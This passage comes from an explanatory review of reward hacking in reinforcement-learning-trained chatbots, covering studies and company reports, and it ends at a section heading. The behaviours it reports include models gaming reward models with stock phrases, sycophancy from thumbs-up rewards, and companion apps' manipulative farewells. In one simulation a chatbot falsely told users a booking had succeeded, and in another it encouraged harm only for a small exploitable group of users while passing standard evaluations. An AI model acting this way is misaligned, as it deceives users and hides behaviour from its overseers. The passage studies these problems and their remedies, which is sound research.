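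No score for single replies can reproduce the squared term, because an average of such scores is always linear in p. If the reward model gives the phrase a bonus or a penalty, the best policy is to use it in every reply or in none. The model can also score the phrase differently in different contexts, but it can't make the score depend on how often the phrase appeared in other people's conversations. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) likewise notes that identifying a tic takes repeated observations across comparable contexts, or recurrence within a long conversation.

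A KL penalty keeps the phrase's share of replies below 100 percent, but the level at which the share settles does not depend on whether the phrase helps users. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the phrase's original odds by e^(δ/β), where δ is the extra reward the phrase earns and β is the penalty's weight. If the phrase starts at 1 percent of replies, δ is 0.1 and β is 0.02, the odds rise by a factor of about 148 and the share settles at 60 percent.

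Dialogue systems trained with reinforcement learning repeated themselves and found easy ways to earn rewards well before today's chatbots. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two simulated speakers talk to each other and penalised turns that resembled the same speaker's previous turn or were likely to draw a dull response such as "I have no idea". The dialogues lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 2.68 for a standard model, but some fell into longer loops in which the speakers kept asking each other's name and age, because the penalty compared each turn only with that speaker's previous one. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, rewarded a chatbot for asking questions and for real users' reactions, including their sentiment,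 their laughter and how long they kept chatting. Without a KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and made every reply 30 tokens long, the maximum allowed. With the penalty, its language stayed plausible but became noticeably more cheerful and polite.

### "Okay" and "galactic"

The most detailed study of rewarded phrases is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026). They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks, for 200 steps each. At each step, the model wrote 16 replies to each of 32 prompts.

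In the counselling task, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation between a counsellor and a patient. The 10,000 conversations came from a private dataset, and the reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The independent measure of quality was MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy holds ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In the creative writing task, the policy wrote short stories. The reward model had learned from people's preferences between stories, and the independent measure was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which scores stories from 0 to 100.

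When the policy trained on the reward model alone, its reward kept rising in both tasks while the benchmark scores rose and then fell. Baldo and colleagues treat this divergence as the sign of reward hacking. They then ran saved versions of the policies on new prompts and counted phrases. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. By the end of training, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. Deployed systems can also come to overuse an image, as OpenAI's chatbots did with creature metaphors.

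A word can become more frequent even if the reward model doesn't favour it. GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so a word can spread by appearing alongside something else that scores well. In one sample, a patient says that their irritation "kinda took over". The policy opens with "Okay", restates the patient's week at length, asks what they would try differently and lists three suggestions. The reward model may have favoured the restatement or the list rather than "Okay".

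Repetition also spread to text that the reward model never scored. In the writing task, the policy reasons privately before it writes its reply. The share of this reasoning that named the prompts' source, the forum r/WritingPrompts, rose from 1 to 59 percent. Baldo and colleagues point out that the reasoning influences the reply, so patterns may carry over between them. They worry that this makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

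### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues propose a three-part remedy, Dynalize, which keeps the reward model and adds penalties for whatever the policy is currently exploiting.

Every five training steps, a large language model called the penalty proposer reads 32 recent replies, their reward-model scores, and labels showing whether each scored above or below its group's average. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring replies, since training already discourages the others, and writes a rule describing each flaw. A rule needs evidence from at least two groups, and another check rejects rules that repeat an existing one.

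The penalty buffer holds the active rules. It takes in at most one new rule at a time and drops a rule once the sampled replies no longer trigger it. The judge, a smaller language model, checks every training reply against all the active rules. The reward for a reply y to a prompt x at training step t is

rₜ(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σⱼ hⱼ(x, y)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, hⱼ is 1 if the reply breaks rule j and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. A reply with a score of 1.2 that breaks two rules gets a reward of 0.2. If opening with "Okay" raises the score by 0.1, a rule against it makes the net effect a loss of 0.4.

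Like the reward model, the judge sees one reply at a time, so it can't tell how common a behaviour is. The proposer can, because it compares replies from many conversations in the buffer, and a rule is dropped once the behaviour disappears. The reward for a reply therefore depends on what the policy has recently done in other conversations, which is impossible with a fixed reward model. This control is crude, since an active rule penalises the first use as heavily as the hundredth. It also works only after a habit has formed. Under Dynalize, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose just as it had without penalties until a rule explicitly covered it.

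The proposer wrote 20 rules for counselling, including rules against asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length and offering a list of options. It also wrote 15 rules for stories, including rules against stakes that escalate to cosmic scale and sentimental epilogues that continue past the ending.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
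|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The final figures are averages over the last 50 steps. The penalties lowered the final reward-model scores from 1.00 to 0.92 in counselling and from 12.19 to 10.93 in story writing, but the benchmark scores improved.

Some of this benefit is available without penalties. Stopping the counselling run at its best point would give a score of 3.69, which recovers two thirds of the 0.45-point gap at the end of training. But the developer would need a trustworthy benchmark to know when to stop, and the best policy trained with penalties still scores 0.23 higher.

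The largest difference was on MindEval's criterion for natural communication, which marks down repeated phrases and formulaic replies. The policy trained on the reward model alone fell from 3.29 at its best point to 2.52 at the end, while the policy trained with penalties ended at 3.66. This criterion accounts for half of the overall gap. Without it, the final scores would average about 3.60 for the reward model alone and 3.89 with penalties, so the penalties seem to have improved more than style.

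Baldo and colleagues also counted how often each policy broke the 20 counselling rules in new conversations. More than 90 percent of replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone broke at least one rule. Its replies broke over four rules on average, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. This is weaker evidence than the benchmark, because only one of the policies was trained using those rules.

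The same language model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties, played MindEval's patients and rated the conversations. When two other language models rated the same conversations, the gaps were 0.46 and 0.64, so the result doesn't depend on using GLM 5.2 as the judge. Language models might still share preferences that clinicians don't. Some of the rules are debatable, such as those against reflecting a patient's words back and against checking whether an observation is right. Psychologists may have had good reasons to prefer such replies, and Dynalize lets a language model override those preferences. Ratings by clinicians would show whether that is justified.

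### Scoring several replies in a conversation

In the experiments so far, the policy wrote one reply to an existing conversation. It never continued a conversation full of its own stock phrases, and the reward model never scored one. Baldo and colleagues therefore repeated the counselling experiment with a simulated patient and up to four replies by the policy. The reward model scored each reply based on the conversation up to that point, and the reward for the conversation was the mean of those scores.

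Averaging the replies' scores removes the direct reward for extra turns, as it did in the training on game dialogues. An additional reply raises the mean only if it scores higher than the average of the earlier replies.

Averaging the scores of the four replies doesn't remove the bonus for phrases. If "Okay" adds 0.1 to the score of any reply, using it in all four raises the mean by 0.1, the same bonus a single reply would get. The bonus would disappear only if the reward model took the earlier replies as input and gave later uses of the phrase a lower score.

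The policy still gamed the reward. MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising, much as before. Dynalize again kept the benchmark score high. It produced 13 rules, some of which matched those from the first experiment. None of the 13 mentions "Okay", so the visible history may have discouraged that word. But one rule describes formulaic reassurance at the start of a reply, and another describes a ritual closing question.

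In this version, Dynalize subtracts each penalty only once per conversation, however many replies break the rule. Once the policy has opened one reply with "Okay", it can do so in the next three without further penalty. With a penalty of 0.5 and a total bonus of 0.1, the policy still earns the most reward by avoiding the word, but that might not hold with a smaller penalty.

Potential-based shaping wouldn't help, because the reward model's scores are the objective. If the trainer instead rewarded only the change in score from one reply to the next, starting from zero, the changes would add up to the score of the last reply, and an "Okay" in that reply would still earn its bonus.

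### Retraining the reward model

An obvious response to a policy that exploits a reward model's preferences is to train those preferences out of the reward model. Dynalize supplies the data for this by identifying replies that break particular rules. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs of replies for counselling. In each pair, the preferred reply broke no rules and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected reply to the same prompt broke at least one rule. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so training examples.

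As before, when a policy was trained on the new reward model alone, its MindEval scores rose and then fell as the reward increased. Dynalize again did better. It found 15 rules, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first set. One is against replies of a single word or fragment, such as "Night.", whereas the earlier rules were mostly about replies that were too long, so the retraining may have overcorrected. Several old habits also reappear on the new list, including stacked questions and restating what the patient said, so it is unclear how thoroughly the retraining removed even the preferences it targeted.

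The reward model's accuracy on a test set of preference pairs did not predict any of this. The original model chose the preferred reply 78.48 percent of the time and the new one 78.61 percent. The test measures accuracy only on replies like those in the test set, and reinforcement learning leads the policy to produce other kinds.

A fixed set of written criteria can fail in the same way as a reward model. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write stories, with a language model scoring them against a rubric. The reward rose steadily, but the model's win rate against its untrained version levelled off within a few hundred steps. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell to 73 percent of its initial value, and the stories repeated more word sequences.

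In their alternative, the judge compared stories in pairs, and they added a new criterion to the rubric every 100 steps, with half of the total weight. The policy then kept 93 percent of its entropy and continued improving for more than 1,000 steps. When they used paired comparisons without adding criteria, entropy fell to 83 percent within 300 steps, so the changing criteria seem to matter. Like Dynalize, this method changes the reward before the policy has fully adapted to it, but it does so on a schedule and doesn't involve detecting particular habits.

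### Padding, questions and copied turns

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to predict the next turn in everyday conversations written by people. Another copy of the same model compared each prediction with the real turn and gave it two scores from 0 to 1, one for similarity in meaning and one for including all of the real turn's relevant information. This direct comparison might seem harder to game than a general judgment of quality.

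The policy learned several ways to score well without sounding like a person. It wrote very long replies, reaffirmed details nobody had questioned, asked needless clarifying questions, put alternative replies in parentheses, and repeated recent turns word for word. The scoring probably explains much of this, because a reply that covers many possibilities is more likely to include the information in the real turn, and the completeness score doesn't penalize the extra material.

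Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler tricks by filtering the replies. They also added a reward based on length, but this introduced other hacks. A limit on length discourages padding but doesn't make the judge better at recognising a natural reply, so the policy can still earn reward from tricks that fit within the limit. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

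The reward reached about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the policy could reason before replying. But the average log-probability the policy assigned to the real human replies (closer to zero is better) fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning. In blind comparisons with the real replies, human raters preferred the untrained model's reply 36.5 percent of the time and never preferred a reply from either model trained with the judge.

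A judge can also reward claims about a reply's quality instead of the quality itself. During training, *Vero* (2026), a model that answers questions about images, began adding assurances that its replies met all the requirements, and its developers added a penalty for such commentary.

Gandhi and colleagues got much better results by dropping the judge and training directly on the probability of the real replies. Ordinary supervised training raised the average log-probability to −1.72, and also rewarding reasoning that made the real reply more likely raised it to −1.24. The model trained with the reasoning reward won 49.75 percent of comparisons with real replies, which is about as well as an imitation can do. This approach suits simulated users, who should talk as people do. But a counselling chatbot needs to reply better than most people would, so its developers can't simply replace the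 reward with a record of what people said.

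## Reports from deployed chatbots

Baldo and colleagues could inspect the reward model and every saved version of the policy as "Okay" spread through their counselling replies. Outsiders usually see only a released chatbot's replies, because companies rarely publish the rewards used to train it. One well-documented exception is OpenAI's investigation of a verbal habit in its own models.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

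OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors around the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company checked the model for verbal tics after users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for the check to include them. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

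Mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time their distribution across ChatGPT's personality settings hinted at the cause. One personality that users could choose, "Nerdy", told the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. The instructions could explain some of that difference, since they asked for playful language.

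To find out whether training was also responsible, OpenAI took replies to the same reinforcement learning task and compared those that contained creature words with those that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the datasets. This figure doesn't show how large the bonus was, though even a small one can make a word more common. Replies that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so scoring pairs that differed only in the creature word would show how much the word itself raised the score.

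OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. In a hypothetical example, if 200 in 10,000 replies mention goblins with the instructions and 2 in 10,000 without them, tripling both rates gives 600 and 6. We would expect this pattern if training made the word more likely with or without the instructions, and the instructions only set the starting rate.

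The habit could also outlast the reward, because developers reuse a model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a later model can learn the habit by imitation. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A KL penalty wouldn't remove a habit learned this way, because it keeps the policy close to a starting model that already has it.

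OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex, its coding product, not to talk about such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

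This is good evidence that a reward contributed to a habit in a public chatbot, but OpenAI didn't report the most direct test, training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after March, but the company attributes that to retiring the personality, not to retraining.

Potential-based shaping would not have prevented the goblins. OpenAI wanted a nerdy style for its own sake, and the reward measured that style badly.

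### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A word search can count mentions of goblins once someone thinks to run it, but it would not have found a more serious problem that OpenAI had missed a year earlier. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

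In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI initially attributed the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies.

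Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but their effects could have added up. Suppose a flattering reply loses 0.3 under the primary reward, and two changes each add 0.2 to the reward for flattery. Either change alone still leaves the reply with a net loss of 0.1, but both together give it a net gain of 0.1, so training starts to encourage flattery.

The combined model's scores on OpenAI's own evaluations also looked good, and users seemed to like the model in a small A/B test, in which some got the new version and others the old one. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

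The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would do well on the test for the same reason it did well in training. In the exercise experiment of Wan and colleagues, by contrast, a wrong recommendation would have counted as wrong even if the model flattered the user.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI planned to keep using feedback but give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release.

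The thumbs-up reward is a plausible cause, but the evidence that it was responsible is weaker than the evidence for the Nerdy reward. OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its reward signals or compare versions trained with and without the new thumbs-up signal. We also can't tell whether approval was part of the objective or only a means to more helpful replies.

### Training on user feedback in simulation

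Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of reward under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to behave safely, talk to simulated users who rated the conversations. They then trained it with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. Unlike comparison-based methods, it doesn't need two replies to the same message. They repeated this cycle several times.

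In one task, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

The researchers then tried filtering the training data with GPT-4o-mini, discarding conversations it classified as harmful. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which avoided the bad rating just as well and was harder for the filter to detect. Mixing in safety data also did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples.

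Another task involved users who wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use. In one version, only 2 percent of these users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those of the model before this training.

The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's evaluations but was still sycophantic to the public, conspicuously enough that OpenAI recognised the problem within days. Behaviour aimed at 2 percent of users would be much harder to notice. A random sample of 50 testers would have a 36 percent chance of including none of those users, and testers who did belong to the group might like what the chatbot told them.

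The simulation can't be used to estimate how many real users reward a chatbot for harming them, because Williams and colleagues wrote that tendency into the simulated users. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough, and their results support this. The chatbot also replied only once or twice in each conversation. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm over the short version, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would learn to prolong a conversation.

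### Choosing replies that keep users talking

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, tested reward models for engagement on its users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained these models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation after a reply. They labelled the last reply or last few replies in a conversation as unengaging and all earlier ones as engaging.

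The chatbot, a six-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, generated several candidate replies, usually four, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself stayed the same, with no fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

Choosing among four candidates limits how far the reward can change behaviour. A reply that the chatbot produces with probability p appears among the four with probability at most 4p, so selection can make it at most four times as common. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, as the spread of "Okay" shows. Chai's results are therefore evidence of what rewarding continuation does to users, but they probably understate what training on the same reward could do.

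According to the paper's abstract, conversations became up to 70 percent longer, but the largest increase in the experiments the paper describes is 54 percent. Part of that increase came from switching to a different chatbot, which alone lengthened conversations by 16 percent. With the original chatbot, the largest increase was 51 percent.

The abstract also says that longer conversations increased retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30 percent. A thirty-day test with three reward models suggests a weaker link between conversation length and retention. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether they would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether they would do both.

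| Reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 percentage points. The reward that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least, so conversation length was an imperfect proxy even for Chai's commercial goal. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, similarly reports that the users with the longest sessions had fewer of them. That is only a correlation, but it's another reason not to treat a long conversation as a sign that someone will return.

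Irvine and colleagues also excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from their average, because a few very long ones made it unstable. This is statistically sensible, but a conversation that grew from 90 messages to 120 would drop out of the average and could lower it. The measure therefore omits the heaviest use, where prolonging conversations would be most worrying.

### Engagement as the goal at Meta

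Meta has used reinforcement learning on chatbots whose stated goal is engagement. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They measured breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and depth, the average use among people who used them. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch improved engagement, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

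The main reward came from a model trained on paid annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. Meta also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether they would write back within ten minutes. It found these signals noisy and ended up using only the predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, to choose examples for supervised training. Reinforcement learning scored single replies to a fixed conversation, so the policy couldn't get more reward by adding turns. It could still learn to write replies that invite an answer, if annotators found those more engaging.

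Version 12 of Meta's policy overfitted to the reward model, according to Nie and colleagues. On messages from public users, the reward model ranked the new version's replies above the old version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful releases. On messages from internal testers, the rate was only 43.7 percent. After the release, depth fell by 2.9 percent and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65 percent as a warning.

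The randomised test with real users showed the same divergence between reward and outcome that Baldo and colleagues saw on their benchmarks. But it compared whole versions of the chatbot, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues also monitor reply length, emojis and stock phrases such as "I feel like", because their reward models could come to reward these features. They ask annotators to flag replies that follow a template, which suggests that repetition was a problem in practice as well as in the laboratory.

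It is harder to tell whether the seven successful versions were better for users. People may have used them more because the characters became better company or because they became harder to leave, and Meta's engagement measures would rise in either case.

### Delayed goodbyes and closing offers

Some companion apps make it harder for users to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two people checked 200 responses from each app for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

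| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app, responded manipulatively to an average of 37.4 percent of farewells. This average covers only conversations in which the user said goodbye, and many people leave without doing so. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5 percent of real conversations with Flourish and 23.2 percent of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot.

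They then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent another 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. All the other tactics also kept people longer than the polite farewell.

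People stayed in the conversation after a manipulative response mainly out of curiosity or to object, and enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after such a response, 75.4 percent repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app. A reward based on the next few messages would not measure that change.

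These results show why rewarding chatbots for continued conversation is risky. Under a version of Chai's label that counts a reply as engaging if the user sends two more messages, the hint about one more thing would usually score higher than a polite goodbye. The continuation reward of Peng and colleagues would also give a low score to a goodbye that lets the user leave.

But the study doesn't show that such a reward caused the behaviour. A character's written personality could include clinging to the user, or the model could have learned dramatic farewells from fiction. The differences between the apps don't identify the cause either. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it had published a method for selecting replies that keep people talking.

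General-purpose assistants have a milder form of the same habit: they end answers by offering more. OpenAI said in its release notes of March 16, 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The second phrase works much like the companion apps' hints, since it withholds information to make the user ask. An offer that begins "If you want" may be useful, for example when someone who asked for a recipe also needs a shopping list.

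OpenAI didn't say how common the teasers were or why the model had learned to write them. The company could investigate the cause as it did with the goblins, by checking which of its rewards gives higher scores to replies that end with an offer.

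## Tests of remedies that change the reward

OpenAI dealt with the goblins by removing the reward that favoured them. Most developers can't do that, because they also need the reward that causes the problem to train the chatbot for its task. They can instead change how they calculate the reward, for example by moving part of it to earlier turns, capping it or deducting a penalty for length. Researchers have tested all three changes, though more often on single answers than on conversations.

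### Redistributing the final reward

Kang and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on conversations. They set the potential to zero at the start and end of each conversation, so the shaping adds no bonus for how it ends. Their benchmark has 180 everyday scenarios, such as splitting a repair bill or booking shared equipment. In each, two language models with private information talk, and then each separately records its own account of the agreed plan. A conversation succeeds only if a program confirms that the records match and satisfy both sides' private conditions, and a language-model judge finds that the conversation supports the plan.

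In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch, and only she knows whether she can attend. If she can, she should present and Leo should review her slides; otherwise, Leo should present. Every scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact and share no correct plan, so a model that always makes the same offer fails at least one.

The terminal reward is 0.8 for a plan that works plus 0.2 for a conversation that supports it. To compute the potential, the researchers ask the model after each of its turns, outside the conversation, which plan it would record if the conversation ended there. The potential is 0.25 if that plan would work. It rises to 0.35 if, in addition, the plan from a parallel conversation in the other version would not work here, which shows that the model has adapted its plan to the private fact. This extra 0.10 is available only after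 the fact has come out in both conversations.

In this invented four-turn example, Maya can attend. The reward for each turn is the change in potential, and the last turn's reward also includes the terminal reward.

| Leo's turn | Potential afterwards | Terminal reward | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: asks about the pitch, and would record that Maya presents | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
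| 2: offers to take over the presentation | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3: has heard that Maya can attend, and agrees to review her slides | 0.35 | 0 | +0.35 |
| 4: records a plan that passes both checks | 0 (fixed) | 1 | +0.65 |
| Total | | 1 | 1.00 |

If Leo chatted for ten more turns before recording the plan, the potential would stay at 0.35 and he would receive no reward for those turns. If the trainer instead rewarded him with the potential itself at every turn, he would receive 3.5 for them, far more than the 1 for succeeding. Early credit is also subtracted from the final reward. If Maya recorded a different plan, the terminal reward would be at most 0.2, and Leo would receive at most 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15 for his last turn.

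Since the total never changes, any benefit must come from the timing of the reward. In the version of PPO that Kang and colleagues used, each token's advantage is a sum of the critic's later prediction errors, with an error's weight falling by 5 percent for each token of distance. An error 100 tokens later keeps only 0.6 percent of its weight. A terminal reward therefore affects early replies mainly through the critic's predictions, whereas a reward at turn 3 affects turn 3 directly.

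The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 384 conversations with a frozen copy of itself and tested it on 240 tasks. The last three rows of the table show the results of changing one part of the method.

| Training | Plan works | Conversation supports it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% |
| PPO, terminal reward only | 50.0% | 33.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO, terminal reward only | 52.9% | 31.3% | 26.3% |
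| PPO with redistribution | 52.9% | 35.4% | 28.3% |
| Comparison plan from the same version | 50.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% |
| Credit shuffled across turns | 50.4% | 32.9% | 26.3% |
| Extra credit before the fact is known | 49.6% | 33.3% | 25.8% |

Redistribution did slightly better than the other methods, succeeding on 68 tasks. Ordinary PPO succeeded on 60, and the three altered versions each succeeded on five or six fewer than redistribution. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could explain all of these gaps. When the trained model played both roles, the averages over three rounds of conversations were 28.3 percent with redistribution and 27.2 percent with ordinary PPO. The improvement over the untrained model is more convincing, but ordinary PPO achieved more than half of it.

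The shuffled-credit result also conflicts with *Coverage, Not Targeting*, in which moving credit to the turns where progress occurred made the agent worse in all five runs. Five runs are better evidence than one, although the tasks differ. It remains unclear whether precise timing helps.

Kang and colleagues didn't train a version that gave the potential as a reward at every turn, which would have been the most useful comparison for studying padded conversations. They also didn't report whether redistribution changed the length of conversations. Their judge fails conversations with repeated exchanges that make no progress, so heavy padding would probably have lowered the scores. Still, the arithmetic gives a much better reason than the experiment to expect that redistribution doesn't encourage padding.

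Redistribution also preserves any fault in the terminal reward. A workable plan still earns 0.8 even if the conversation doesn't support it. In the tasks about dividing resources, the trained model's plans worked 77.5 percent of the time, but only 17.5 percent of its conversations passed both checks, the same share as before training. A developer who cared about those conversations would have to change the terminal reward, perhaps by giving a reward only when both checks pass.

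### Clipping and differencing step rewards

The closest parallel to a padded conversation is a mathematical solution that a model pads with extra steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, gave models 5 points for a correct answer plus a score for every step. A process reward model scored each step by estimating, from 0 to 1, whether the solution was correct so far. This is a level reward, since a step earns its full score even if it achieves nothing.

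The models learned to write many short, pointless steps. One solution began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and continued with steps that were a single word or an emoji. The emoji scored 0.20, so 25 such steps would earn as much as a correct answer. The whole solution earned 146 points. On a test of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 24.9 percent right before training and 30.6 percent after training that rewarded only correct answers. With the step scores added to the reward, it got 11.2 percent right after one pass through the training data.

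Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, Clip, replaces a step's score p with

min(p − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. With η at 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing and one that scores 0.2 loses 0.7. No step can earn a positive reward, so padding can't increase the total. But a correct step that the process reward model underrates also loses points, which gives the model a reason to leave it out.

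The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets a reward of 0, and the step before it keeps its full score. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.9. Inserting ten filler steps that score 0.2 each before the last step would add 2 points to the raw total. The Delta total would still be 0.9, because every score after the first cancels, leaving only the first step's score, which can't exceed 1.

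This is weaker than potential-based shaping, which subtracts the score before a step rather than after it. PPO judges a step by the rewards that follow it. Under Delta, these rewards add up to the step's own score if another step follows, and to zero if the solution ends there. When the model is choosing its next step, a filler step that scores 0.9 therefore looks 0.9 better than finishing. The subtraction that offsets this applies to the previous step, which the model has already written. The incentive to add filler is small compared with the 5 points for a correct answer. Clipping the scores first removes it, because then no step scores above zero.

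Both repairs stopped the collapse, but the step rewards then added little to the accuracy achieved by rewarding correct answers alone. Accuracy was 30.3 percent with Clip, 30.7 percent with Delta and 31.4 percent with Clip followed by Delta, compared with 30.6 percent for rewarding correct answers alone. The combination scored between 0.2 and 0.9 points higher than rewarding correct answers alone on five of six models and 0.4 points lower on the sixth.

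These older experiments used models with at most seven billion parameters. Later work agreed on the cause but used a different remedy. According to Yang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that adding up step scores was a primary cause of this kind of gaming, and that it became much less severe when they valued a solution by its lowest remaining step score. If the remaining scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the value is 0.7. Adding ten steps that score 0.9 doesn't change the value, but adding one that scores 0.2 lowers it to 0.2. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists Clip and Delta as defences against repetition and excessive length.

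A chatbot trainer could apply any of these formulas to turns instead of steps. This is risky because users, unlike a mathematics problem, respond to each turn. If the formula takes the minimum, one necessary but badly received reply, such as a correction, would determine the value of the whole conversation.

### Bounding a reward model's score

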